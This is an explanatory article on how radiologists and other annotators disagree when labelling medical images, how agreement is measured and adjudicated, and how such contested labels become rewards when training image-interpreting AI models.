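# Annotator disagreement about what an image shows, and its effect on models trained from feedback

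## How judgements about images become training rewards

Many AI models that interpret images learn from labels that people supply. An annotator, which here means anyone who judges an image, a recording or a model's answer, writes down what a scan or photograph shows, and developers train a model to reproduce that label. Qualified annotators often label the same image differently. Radiologists, who call the annotator a "reader", have measured this disagreement for decades. It now affects more models because developers also convert labels into rewards, the numerical scores used to train models that write free-form answers about images.

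Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest radiographs, in two separate panels of three. On one image, some readers marked a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall) at the top of the left lung, while others marked nothing there. Each panel then discussed the image anonymously in writing, after which one panel recorded a pneumothorax and the other recorded none.

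Suppose two of a panel's three readers mark a pneumothorax at first look and the third does not. A training set usually stores one label per finding, so someone has to combine the three readings. A majority vote gives "present". Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) used this rule in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*. Three specialists labelled 420 radiographs for 14 conditions, and the team scored its algorithm against the majority label. The final label omits the third reader's answer and any sign that the image was hard. Developers can use the label to score models, and they can also store it as the answer that earns a reward. A model that receives many such rewards becomes more likely to report a pneumothorax in similar images.

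Most training images are never labelled by a panel. In *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) note that annotation projects generally use a single reader or extract labels automatically from existing hospital reports, and that radiologists tend to leave borderline findings out of those reports. In *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, Steiner and Shetty (2019) describe a project at Google in which a text model extracted labels from reports for more than 560,000 training images and radiologists looked at about 37,000 images themselves. Panels of three settled the labels only for the images used for tuning and testing. Measured against the panels' labels, individual radiologists found about 79% of the pneumothoraces in one image collection and 52% in the other. A single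 reader's "absent" label is therefore weak evidence in a hard collection, but it carries the same weight in a training file as any other label.

### What is there and what the label records

Air either had or had not leaked around that patient's lung, regardless of what any radiologist concluded. The ground truth is what is actually in the image or the situation. The reference standard is the set of labels that people use in its place to train or score a model, and it can be wrong. Duggan's two panels gave opposite answers to the same question, so at most one matched the ground truth, yet either answer could have gone into a dataset as the correct one.

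Writers on medical AI often use "ground truth" and "reference standard" interchangeably. *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026), an article on diagnosing endometriosis with AI, defines the ground truth as the reference standard that developers use for labelling, although the accepted "gold standard" for that disease is itself unsettled. In *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) ask authors to stop using the term "ground truth". It comes from meteorology, where it meant an observation made on the ground instead of by remote sensing, and they object that it implies a certainty which medical labels lack. They also ask authors to report who the annotators were, what instructions they had, how much they varied and how the team resolved the differences. Such requests are now common. In *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in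 Radiology* (2026), 13 of the 16 guideline documents covered require authors to define the reference standard or describe the annotation.

Better evidence can bring the reference standard closer to the ground truth. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) used CT, which images the chest in cross-section, to decide whether each of seven abnormalities was present. A team of readers then decided by consensus whether each abnormality confirmed by CT could reasonably be identified on the ordinary radiograph. This second step matters for training because a small pneumothorax may be present in the patient but leave no usable trace on the radiograph, and a model rewarded for reporting it anyway will learn to guess. The reference standard therefore still depended on human judgement about what the radiograph showed, even with CT.

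Agreement after discussion does not prove much by itself either. Kulkarni and his co-authors cite an earlier chest radiograph study in which adjudication (reviewing disagreements until a label emerges) raised consensus among radiologists from 41.8% to 96.8%. This increase does not establish how much accuracy improved, as shown by the pneumothorax that was settled in two opposite ways.

### Disagreeing about the image and disagreeing about the answer

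Annotators can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with the image. Suppose all three radiologists agree that the pneumothorax is present, and a developer gives them two draft reports that both mention it. One draft is two sentences long, and the other describes the heart, bones and diaphragm before the lungs. Two radiologists prefer the long draft and one prefers the short one. This is a preference disagreement, which a CT scan would not settle, whereas the dispute over the pneumothorax itself is perceptual. A practical way to distinguish the two is to ask what further evidence ought to change an annotator's answer, which would be a better picture of the chest for the pneumothorax and, at most, more information about who will read the report and why for the drafts.

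Researchers who work on text have drawn similar distinctions, but these do not quite fit images. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) reviews a taxonomy that separates subjective disagreement from noise, which includes sloppy work, ambiguity and missing information. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and reserves "disagreement" for legitimate differences of degree, as when one annotator rates a pair of answers good and normal and another rates them good and bad. Neither scheme has an obvious place for the disagreement about the pneumothorax, where every reader may have been careful and consistent but at least one was wrong.

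Disagreements over pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lungs, are harder to classify as perception or preference. Early oedema may show only as slightly heavier lines in the lung tissue. Duggan and colleagues describe readers who looked at "minimal interstitial prominence" and differed over whether to call it normal or mild oedema. They class this as a threshold disagreement because the readers see the same lines but differ on whether the lines are marked enough to count as oedema.

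Disagreement about whether a scan shows mild oedema is mostly perceptual, since there is a fact about the patient's lungs and further tests bear on it. But the label "mild oedema" also depends on a convention about where normal ends. Two radiologists could agree about every faint line on the same CT scan and still place that boundary differently, perhaps because one worries more about missing early heart failure. A written definition can remove this part of the dispute, but more looking will not, which is why Duggan and colleagues recommend clear definitions. In their own study, they counted only oedema that was at least moderate, because preliminary data had shown heavy disagreement between "mild" and "no" oedema. That made the labels more useful but also changed the question, and a model trained on them would learn nothing about the faint lines.

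Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find the same thing in ratings of chatbot answers. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, so their ratings differ even though they may share the same values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer might reasonably build models that adapt to different users if the annotators want different things, but should fix the question if they read the criterion differently. They add that asking people twice will not expose the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives stable answers. A radiologist who always calls faint lines mild oedema would also give stable answers.

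The distinction becomes hard to keep once annotators compare whole answers. If one draft report mentions the pneumothorax and the other omits it, a radiologist who sees the air will choose the first draft, one who does not will choose the second, and a third may choose on style without checking the lung. The data file records their choices without the reasons.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

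Knowing how well annotators agreed is useful before training on their labels, but the raw percentage can overstate their agreement. For example, two readers might check the same 100 images for one finding.

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: yes** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Reader A: no** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 80 images, so the raw agreement is 0.80. But each reader says "no" 80% of the time, and two people who handed out answers at random in those proportions would often coincide. Both would say "yes" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the images and "no" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure for two annotators, expresses the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was available:

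$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Rare findings lower kappa. When nearly every image is negative, two readers will agree on most images by chance, so $P_e$ is close to 1 and a few disagreements remove most of the possible agreement beyond chance. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) constructed examples in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. With a raw agreement of 0.85, kappa is 0.70 when the two categories are about equally common, but 0.32 when one is far more common. In a table where the readers agree on 90 images out of 100, all in the common category, and split on the other ten, kappa is slightly negative.

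Statisticians dispute whether this is a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* (2024) reports the complaint that kappa gives skilled readers no credit for correctly recognising that most cases belong to one class, and that it unrealistically treats chance agreement as if readers always guess. There is also a case for kappa. In the table above, at least one reader said "yes" on 30 images, and both did on only 10. Those 30 images matter for training a model to find the rare class, and the raw agreement of 0.80 obscures them. One old remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala mention, is to report agreement on positives and negatives separately. In this table, dividing the matching "yes" answers by all "yes" answers gives 0.50, and the same calculation for "no" gives 0.875. Together these are more informative than either the raw 0.80 or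 the kappa of 0.375. For larger panels, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) also advises checking kappa for each category.

Cohen's kappa has a practical limit as well, since it needs the same two readers throughout. Panels seldom work like that. Duggan and colleagues drew three readers at random for each image, from a pool of four radiologists for one panel and five for the other, and for this reason they used Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha starts from disagreement:

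$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, computes $D_o$ by pairing the labels within each image, weighting the pairs so that each image counts in proportion to its number of labels. Images with only one label are excluded. He computes $D_e$ by pooling all the labels that can be paired, regardless of which annotator gave them. His worked example has four observers and twelve items. Of the 48 possible values, 7 are missing and one has no other value to pair with, which leaves 40, and alpha is 0.743.

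The table of 100 images has 200 labels, 160 "no" and 40 "yes", and the 20 split images give an alpha of 1 − (199 × 20)/(160 × 40), or about 0.378, which is almost the same as kappa. Alpha is also as sensitive as kappa to rare findings. Duggan and colleagues point out that even findings with an alpha near 0.3 had raw agreement above 70%. No measure of this kind can detect an error that all the readers share, because the calculation counts it as agreement.

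### Two routes from label to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces several answers to a question, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number. The training step then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats, often on the same questions. No step examines the patient, so anything the policy learns about pneumothorax at this stage has to come through the scores. Developers commonly produce these scores in one of two ways.

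One way is to learn the score from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better, and developers fit a reward model, a separate model whose output is a single number for any answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard form, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x, y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

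$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 means about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all comparisons, the loss

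$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly strong. Each term has one winner and one loser, so a panel that splits two to one has to enter the formula in some simplified form or as several conflicting comparisons.

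The fitted reward model then scores answers that no annotator has seen. Because it only approximates human judgement, developers usually subtract a penalty from its scores. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It limits how far training can shift the policy towards answers with flawed high scores, but it does not correct a preference based on a misread image.

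The other way to turn judgements into rewards uses no learned judge. Developers store a reference answer for each question, and a program gives a reward when the policy's answer matches it and little or nothing when it does not. This is a reference-based reward. Lambert treats it under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which also includes running a computer program against tests, and recalls that he and his colleagues first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name would have suited arithmetic, where a stored answer of 77 is the true sum of the primes below 20. For a radiograph, the stored answer is a reader's label or a panel's vote, but the program checks for a match in the same way. Current medical work tends to blur this distinction. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a reward for radiology reports that verifies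 whether the findings match "ground truth evidence", although the program can only compare them with a reference standard.

In *InfiMed2*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used stored reference answers to prepare training examples before any training with rewards. For each medical image question, they sampled eight responses from a teacher model and counted how many matched the reference answer. With six or more matches, they built the example from the teacher's own correct explanations. With fewer than three, they discarded the question. With three to five, they gave a stronger model the image, the question and the reference answer, and had it write a new response. This filtering will remove many bad labels, but it can keep a disputed one. Suppose the stored answer for the disputed radiograph is "no pneumothorax", and the teacher reports a pneumothorax in half of its responses. The stronger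 model would then be given the disputed answer and would likely write a fluent explanation of why the lung is normal. Zhu and colleagues then trained the smaller of their two models with verifiable rewards, on questions selected by difficulty, which they judged from the outcomes of eight attempts.

If a policy answers "pneumothorax" on four of eight attempts at an image, the labels from Duggan's two panels would push it in opposite directions. One panel's label rewards those four answers, so the policy shifts towards reporting pneumothorax, while the other's gives them no reward and the policy shifts away from it. One image has little effect on a large model, but a panel that habitually reads faint lines as positive pushes the policy the same way repeatedly. Lambert notes that methods which compare the attempts within a group learn little when all of them succeed or all of them fail. Mixed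 results give the strongest push, and images that divide radiologists may well also divide a model's attempts. If so, contested labels would influence the policy more than their number in the dataset suggests.

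## Chest radiographs read by two independent panels

If a second panel would have labelled an image differently, a model rewarded for matching the first panel's label is partly learning the judgments particular to that panel's readers. Most projects convene only one panel, so they can't tell how often this happens. Duggan and colleagues had two panels read every image, so they could compare methods of combining readings by how closely the two panels' results matched.

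The 1,100 frontal radiographs came from 1,100 patients at five hospitals in India. Any one abnormality is rare in ordinary practice, so the researchers searched the hospital reports for keywords and chose about 500 images that were probably abnormal and 600 that were probably normal. One panel drew its readers from a group of four board-certified radiologists, and the other from a separate group of five. The two groups had no contact. The readers looked for six findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy patch where something has replaced the air in the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pulmonary oedema, fractures, nodules (small round spots) and pneumothorax. They marked each one "present" or "absent". For nodules and pneumothorax they could also choose "hedge", which the analysis counted as "present".

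Each of a panel's three readers first labelled the image alone. If their labels differed, they discussed the image in writing on a website, taking turns in a random order that changed each round. At each turn, a reader reopened the image, saw the others' labels and comments, and labelled it again, adding a comment if needed. The discussion was anonymous, and the readers didn't have to be online at the same time. It ended when all three agreed on every finding, including details such as location and severity, or after two rounds. One panel continued for up to three more rounds so that the team could see whether further discussion helped. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. An image could receive nine readings by the end of the second round, compared with three for a simple vote.

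### How well the two panels agreed

Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to establish the ground truth, so they measured reproducibility as Krippendorff's alpha between the two panels' labels. For single readers, they drew one reader at random from each panel and averaged the result over 100 draws. The majority vote and the maximum-sensitivity vote both use the readings that the radiologists made alone. The maximum-sensitivity vote counts a finding as present if any of the three readers reports it.

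| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Maximum-sensitivity vote | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority voting produced higher agreement than single readers on every finding, but no method was best for all of them. For fractures, agreement was 0.75 with the maximum-sensitivity vote and 0.64 with the majority vote. For airspace opacity, the maximum-sensitivity vote did no better than a single reader. Adjudication raised agreement most for oedema, but for nodules it produced slightly lower agreement than a majority vote. The paper's abstract lists pneumothorax among the findings that adjudication improved.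 The table supports this only in comparison with single readers, since agreement was 0.51 both before and after the discussion.

Differences of a few hundredths may be noise. Duggan and colleagues attribute the larger ones to what the readers disagreed about.

### Overlooking, grading and naming a finding

Disagreements about fractures were detection disagreements, in which one reader notices something that another misses. In one radiograph, individual readers overlooked a break in the right second rib but quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. The panel whose discussions the team charted in detail eventually labelled every disputed fracture "present", so one reader marking a fracture as present was a good sign that the whole panel would agree. This is why counting a fracture as present if any reader reported it gave about the same agreement as the full discussion, and required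 as few as a third of the readings.

Accepting any reader's report works badly when readers disagree about thresholds, as with oedema, because the label then depends on whichever of the three has the lowest threshold. Discussion mostly changed labels from positive to negative. In one panel, 33 of the 116 images initially positive for oedema ended as negative. Agreement between the panels rose, but only to 0.44, perhaps because each panel had worked out its own boundary. Cardiomegaly is also a matter of degree, but a reader can measure the width of the heart against the width of the chest. In one case, a reader in the minority used this measurement to persuade the other two.

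Most disagreements about airspace opacity were about classification. Panel members could clearly see the patch but disagreed about whether it was, for example, an infection or fluid from oedema. One panel split between opacity and oedema on 51 images. After discussion, it settled on opacity for 20 of them, oedema for 11, both for 15 and neither for five. A maximum-sensitivity vote would have recorded both findings on all 51, matching the panel's conclusion in fewer than a third of cases.

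Newer datasets show the same difficulty with opacity. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, had 17 chest radiologists check labels on 1,000 radiographs, with three radiologists per image. Kappa between each reader and the majority was 0.48 for airspace opacity and roughly 0.74 to 0.81 for most other findings. These figures overstate agreement, because each reader's own vote counted towards the majority and all three started from the same suggested labels, which language models had extracted from the original report.

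Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, asked their senior radiologist to review disagreements over 650 radiographs from Cambridge. "Lung opacity" describes any increase in density, while "consolidation" means that something has filled the air spaces. In a hospital, radiologists use the patient's history to decide how specific to be. Without it, one annotator may write the broad term and another the narrow one. The label "pleural other" is an even clearer example in *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset with 22,712 radiographs that several people read. It covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lung's lining. Readers tended to name the specific change and leave the broad label blank, and kappa was only 0.23. *CheXthought* attributes most of the disagreement in its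 data to unclear label definitions and rules out the rarity of the findings as the main cause.

A reader can overlook a nodule on a radiograph, doubt that it is real, or mistake it for something else. Agreement also dropped after adjudication partly because one panel had become more likely to answer "hedge" where the other answered "absent". The analysis treated a hedge as "present", so this uncertainty counted as disagreement.

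### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that each of three readers spots a subtle fracture with probability $p = 0.4$, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them report it is

$$P(\text{majority}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352$$

and the chance that at least one does is

$$P(\text{any}) = 1 - (1-p)^3 = 1 - 0.216 = 0.784$$

The majority reports the fracture 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reader, because a majority vote makes a miss more likely when each reader is more likely than not to miss. If each reader would catch 80% of some plainer kind of fracture, the majority would catch 90%. Two independent panels would both report the fracture about 61% of the time if one reader's report is enough, and about 12% if each panel needs a majority.

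The maximum-sensitivity vote produces more false alarms than the majority vote. If each reader wrongly reports a fracture on 2% of the images that have none, the same formulas give a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the majority and 5.9% for the maximum-sensitivity vote. The effect on a dataset depends on how rare fractures are. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 radiographs, 50 of which show a subtle fracture.

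| | Single reader | Majority vote | Maximum-sensitivity vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractures found, out of 50** | 20 | 18 | 39 |
| **False alarms, out of 950** | 19 | 1 | 56 |

More than half of the "present" labels from the maximum-sensitivity vote would be wrong here, and a reference-based reward would reinforce the policy for repeating them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per reader, the same rule would give only about six false alarms and would be hard to improve on. The fracture results suggest that the real rate was low, since random false alarms would have made the two panels disagree more, and readers would presumably have rejected some of them in discussion. But nearly half of the images in that study were probably abnormal. In an ordinary collection, where almost every image is negative, even a low rate produces many false labels for each fracture found.

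The calculation also assumes that readers miss fractures independently. Suppose instead that each reader catches 80% of one half of the subtle fractures, and that no reader can see the other half. Each reader still finds 40% overall, but the maximum-sensitivity vote finds only about 50%. Duggan and colleagues suggest that larger panels could reduce detection errors further. This is true of scattered oversights, but not of errors that the whole panel shares.

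Their advice depends on the type of disagreement. They recommend the maximum-sensitivity vote for fractures and, less firmly, for pneumothorax. For oedema and cardiomegaly, they suggest agreeing on thresholds beforehand and then seeking a consensus. They think a majority vote may be enough when readers disagree about what to call a finding, though some cases, including nodules, may need another kind of scan. The usual practice of applying one aggregation rule to a whole dataset will therefore suit some labels better than others.

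### What discussion settles

Across all six findings and both panels, 88% of disputes ended within two rounds, and the largest change came in the first. But a panel can reach agreement without getting any closer to what another panel would say.

The image in which only one panel found a pneumothorax shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all radiologists would see a pneumothorax in that image. A panel of three would then start with a majority for "present" half of the time and a majority for "absent" the other half. If discussion only persuades the minority to adopt the majority's label, each panel ends up unanimous, but two panels still contradict each other half of the time. The figures for pneumothorax fit this account, since readers changed their labels in both directions during the discussions and agreement between the panels did not change.

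After adjudication, the panel drawn from the group of five radiologists also reported more positives than the other panel for every finding except fractures. It marked 25 to 37 more images positive for cardiomegaly and pneumothorax, and 50 to 66 more for airspace opacity, oedema and nodules. A policy rewarded with this panel's labels would learn to report almost every finding more often than one rewarded with the other panel's labels. Someone would have to compare the two panels' records to notice the difference.

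Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had a similar problem with a panel of one radiologist and two trainees, who graded 50 knee radiographs for osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 4. Working alone, the readers were mostly within a grade of each other, but kappa for the exact grade was only 0.18. They then met to discuss the images on which they disagreed about whether the disease was present. No fixed rule determined the final grade, so two images with the same individual grades could receive different final ones. Some of this may be legitimate, since two knees can receive the same grades for different reasons, but it also means that nobody could work out the final grade from the individual ones. After the meeting, 23 of the 50 images were in grade 1, the doubtful grade between healthy and diseased, whereas the public dataset had listed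 all 50 as clearly healthy or clearly diseased.

Even unanimous scores can change when the same observers read the same images again. In *Repeatability of radiographic assessments for feline hip dysplasia* (2022), three observers scored the same images of 196 cat hips twice. They agreed unanimously on 93 hips in the first reading. In the second, they disagreed about 27 of these and agreed on a different score for another six, so roughly a third of the unanimous scores did not recur.

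In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied sleep recordings, which technologists divide into 30-second windows and sort into five stages by looking at the traces. Twelve panels of three disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows. They then discussed these anonymously online, and had to cite a rule from the official guidelines each time they gave a label. After three rounds, 37% of the disputes were unresolved. Five possible answers leave more room for disagreement than two, which may explain part of the difference from Duggan's results. The best predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement over whether a basic feature, such as slow brain waves, was present. Differences in the panel members' experience also made disputes harder to resolve, but mattered less.

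A second round of adjudication by different people can check the first, but few projects run one. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) did so for text, using medical experts who ruled on suspected errors in chatbot answers. Many of these were detection disagreements, since the first annotators had often not flagged statements that the experts judged to be wrong. Two experts separately adjudicated 114 passages and gave the same ruling on 81% of them, but alpha was only 0.05. Both said "error" on 90 passages and "no error" on just two, so nearly all of their agreement came from how often each said "error". Cecil and Freedman advise treating an adjudicator's ruling as one more perspective on the data.

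### Dominant voices and anonymous panels

Discussion can also spread one person's opinion through a panel. Duggan and colleagues raise the risk of a "dominant voice in the room", especially where panel members differ in experience, citing *Consensus interpretation in imaging research* (Bankier, Levine and colleagues, 2010). A junior radiologist may give way to a senior one without having seen anything new in the image, so a label attributed to three readers may reflect only one reader's opinion.

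Before building their website, Schaekermann and colleagues recorded 106 minutes of discussion among three sleep technologists in one room. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert, and jokes about each other's scoring habits got in the way. A video call with the same three people had similar problems. The team then hid everyone's identity and background, and in a pilot the written comments were short and mostly about the guidelines. These observations come from a single panel, without a controlled comparison, but they support the design that both teams chose.

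Anonymity hides readers' seniority, but a reader who opens the discussion and finds two labels against one still feels some pressure to join the two. If this pressure had decided most cases, adjudication in Duggan's study would have reproduced the majority vote, which it often did not. Single readers persuaded their panels about fractures, and in another image two readers took several rounds to accept a rounded opacity that they had both missed at first. The study doesn't show how much conformity remained in the other cases, because it had no panel that discussed the images under real names. For retinal photographs, *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) found that four remote panels agreed closely with one that met in person, with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96, so the setting of the discussion may matter little when the grading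 scale is well defined.

Another way to avoid group pressure is to let a senior arbiter decide, but the arbiter may still be influenced by the other experts' votes. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* (2026), a senior expert settled the labels for 115 cases after seeing how three other experts had voted. One expert had dissented in 45 of the cases, and the arbiter sided with the other two every time. The majority may have been right in all 45, or the arbiter may have deferred to it. The labels alone don't show which, so the study warns that agreement with them is not independent validation.

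The Cambridge arbiter had the opposite habit, and evidently sided nearly always with whichever consultant reported a finding. Fytas and colleagues had two consultants label each radiograph and a senior radiologist resolve their disagreements, then tested which simple rule came closest to the final labels. Counting a finding as present if either consultant had marked it gave a kappa of about 0.90 for both consolidation and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Requiring both consultants to mark it gave only 0.57 and 0.21, respectively. A small neural network trained on the arbiter's decisions matched the final labels for atelectasis perfectly, using the consultants' labels without the image. It may have memorised some of those labels, but the simple rule's success also suggests that the arbiter followed a predictable policy.

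The Cambridge figure shows that a maximum-sensitivity vote can imitate one arbiter. Duggan's 0.43 for airspace opacity, a category that includes consolidation and atelectasis, shows that the same rule, applied to two separate panels, gives labels that often differ. The studies measured different things, so these results need not conflict. Without a second arbiter, nobody knows whether the Cambridge labels would reproduce any better.

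Whichever procedure a project uses, having each reader label the image alone first can preserve evidence of disagreement. *Are two readers more reliable than one?* (2013), a study of neck scans, warns that observer variation cannot be assessed if readers reach a consensus without first making separate readings. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) looked at 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images. One grader had labelled 17% of them, two graders 26% and three or more 25%, while the rest did not specify a number. Some studies with a single grader called for adjudication only where the grader and the AI disagreed. Adjudicating only those cases can change the marking of an AI answer from wrong to right but never the reverse, and it leaves any mistakes the grader and the AI share uncorrected.

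### Adjudicated labels as a test for models

Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, used adjudicated labels to test the Google models that had learned mostly from hospital reports. The test set had 1,818 images from an Indian hospital network and 1,962 from a public American collection, and the panels again discussed them anonymously online. Four other radiologists read the same images individually, for comparison with the models. In one image that Steiner and Shetty show, the panel and the model both reported a pneumothorax that the individual readers had missed. Those readers were wrong according to the adjudicated label, but another panel might have agreed with them, given how Duggan's two panels differed on pneumothorax.

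Majkowska and colleagues scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. On the hospital images, the AUC was 0.95 for pneumothorax, 0.91 for airspace opacity, 0.86 for fractures and 0.72 for nodules or masses. On the public images, the AUC for nodules or masses was 0.91. The models may have been worse at finding nodules in the hospital images, or the labels there may have been less dependable. With only one panel per image, we can't tell which from the scores. Less dependable labels are a plausible explanation, because Duggan's radiographs also came from Indian hospitals and the two panels that adjudicated them reached an alpha of only 0.33 on nodules.

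## Annotators who agree and are wrong: lung nodules and robot video

A second panel can reveal labels that depend on who read the image, but not a mistake that both panels make. Annotators make the same mistakes when they share a view, training or instructions, and finding these mistakes requires evidence other than their readings. For lung cancer this evidence often exists, because pathologists can examine tissue from the nodule. Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) used it in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* to test how well radiologists' combined judgements substitute for the true diagnosis.

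### Cancers missing from the reference standard

Huh and colleagues collected chest radiographs from 50 patients with pathology-confirmed lung cancer and 50 people with normal CT scans. Ten thoracic radiologists read all 100 images independently. The team turned their readings into five reference standards: the most experienced expert's opinion, a majority vote of seven experts, a consensus reached by two experts in a meeting, a consensus reached the same way by three, and an estimate from latent class analysis, a statistical method explained below. Ten other radiologists then read the same images, first alone and a month later with a commercial AI detector's marks. The team scored these radiologists, and the detector by itself, against each expert standard and the clinical gold standard, which was pathology for the cancers and CT for the controls.

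Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader reports, and specificity is the share of normal images that the reader calls normal.

| Scored against | Radiologists alone: sensitivity | Radiologists alone: specificity | Detector alone: sensitivity | Detector alone: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinical gold standard** | 66.4% | 94.2% | 82.6% | 100% |
| **Most experienced expert** | 77.3% | 88.2% | 87.0% | 86.6% |
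| **Majority of seven** | 83.8% | 87.9% | 94.6% | 85.5% |
| **Consensus of two** | 84.6% | 84.7% | 97.5% | 83.5% |
| **Consensus of three** | 84.8% | 84.9% | 94.1% | 82.1% |
| **Latent class analysis** | 83.2% | 89.6% | 97.4% | 90.0% |

Every expert standard made sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. For the radiologists working alone, sensitivity was 11 to 18 points too high and specificity 5 to 10 points too low.

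Approximate counts explain both errors. The majority vote labelled about 34 of the 50 cancers as cancer. It labelled the other 16 "absent", along with the 50 healthy controls, making 66 negatives. The detector flagged about 41 cancers and none of the controls. About 32 of those cancers were among the majority's 34, so its sensitivity appeared to be about 94%. The other nine were among the 16 that the majority had missed, so they counted as false alarms. A reference-based reward built on the majority's labels would reward a model for calling these nine images normal, but not for correctly reporting the cancers.

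Judged by the expert standards, the detector also seemed to help the radiologists much less than it actually did. By the clinical gold standard, it raised their sensitivity by 6.4 points and their specificity by 3.5. By the majority vote, sensitivity rose by only 2.8 points and specificity fell by 0.6.

Huh and colleagues suspect that the experts and the other radiologists missed many of the same cancers because both groups mostly report plainly visible nodules. They found the same bias in the detector's scores and note that its developers trained it on cancers that experts could see on radiographs.

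The researchers, who had the CT scans, classed eight of the 50 cancers as not visible on the radiograph, so some of the missed cancers may have been impossible to see. But if the majority missed about 16 cancers, at least eight of those were visible. The size of the bias will differ elsewhere, since the sample was small, half of the images showed cancer and all the radiologists had years of experience in chest imaging. Two of the researchers had received grants from the detector's maker, although the bias was in the same direction for radiologists working without the detector.

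### Reference standards read from the same scan

CT shows many nodules that a radiograph hides, but someone still has to find them on the scan. The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) built a public collection of CT scans for this purpose, which had grown to 1,018 scans according to *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images*. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* describes how four radiologists marked each scan alone, then reviewed it with everyone's marks visible and revised their own. The consortium kept all four sets of marks without forcing a consensus. The second review can recover a nodule that three readers missed, but not one that all four missed.

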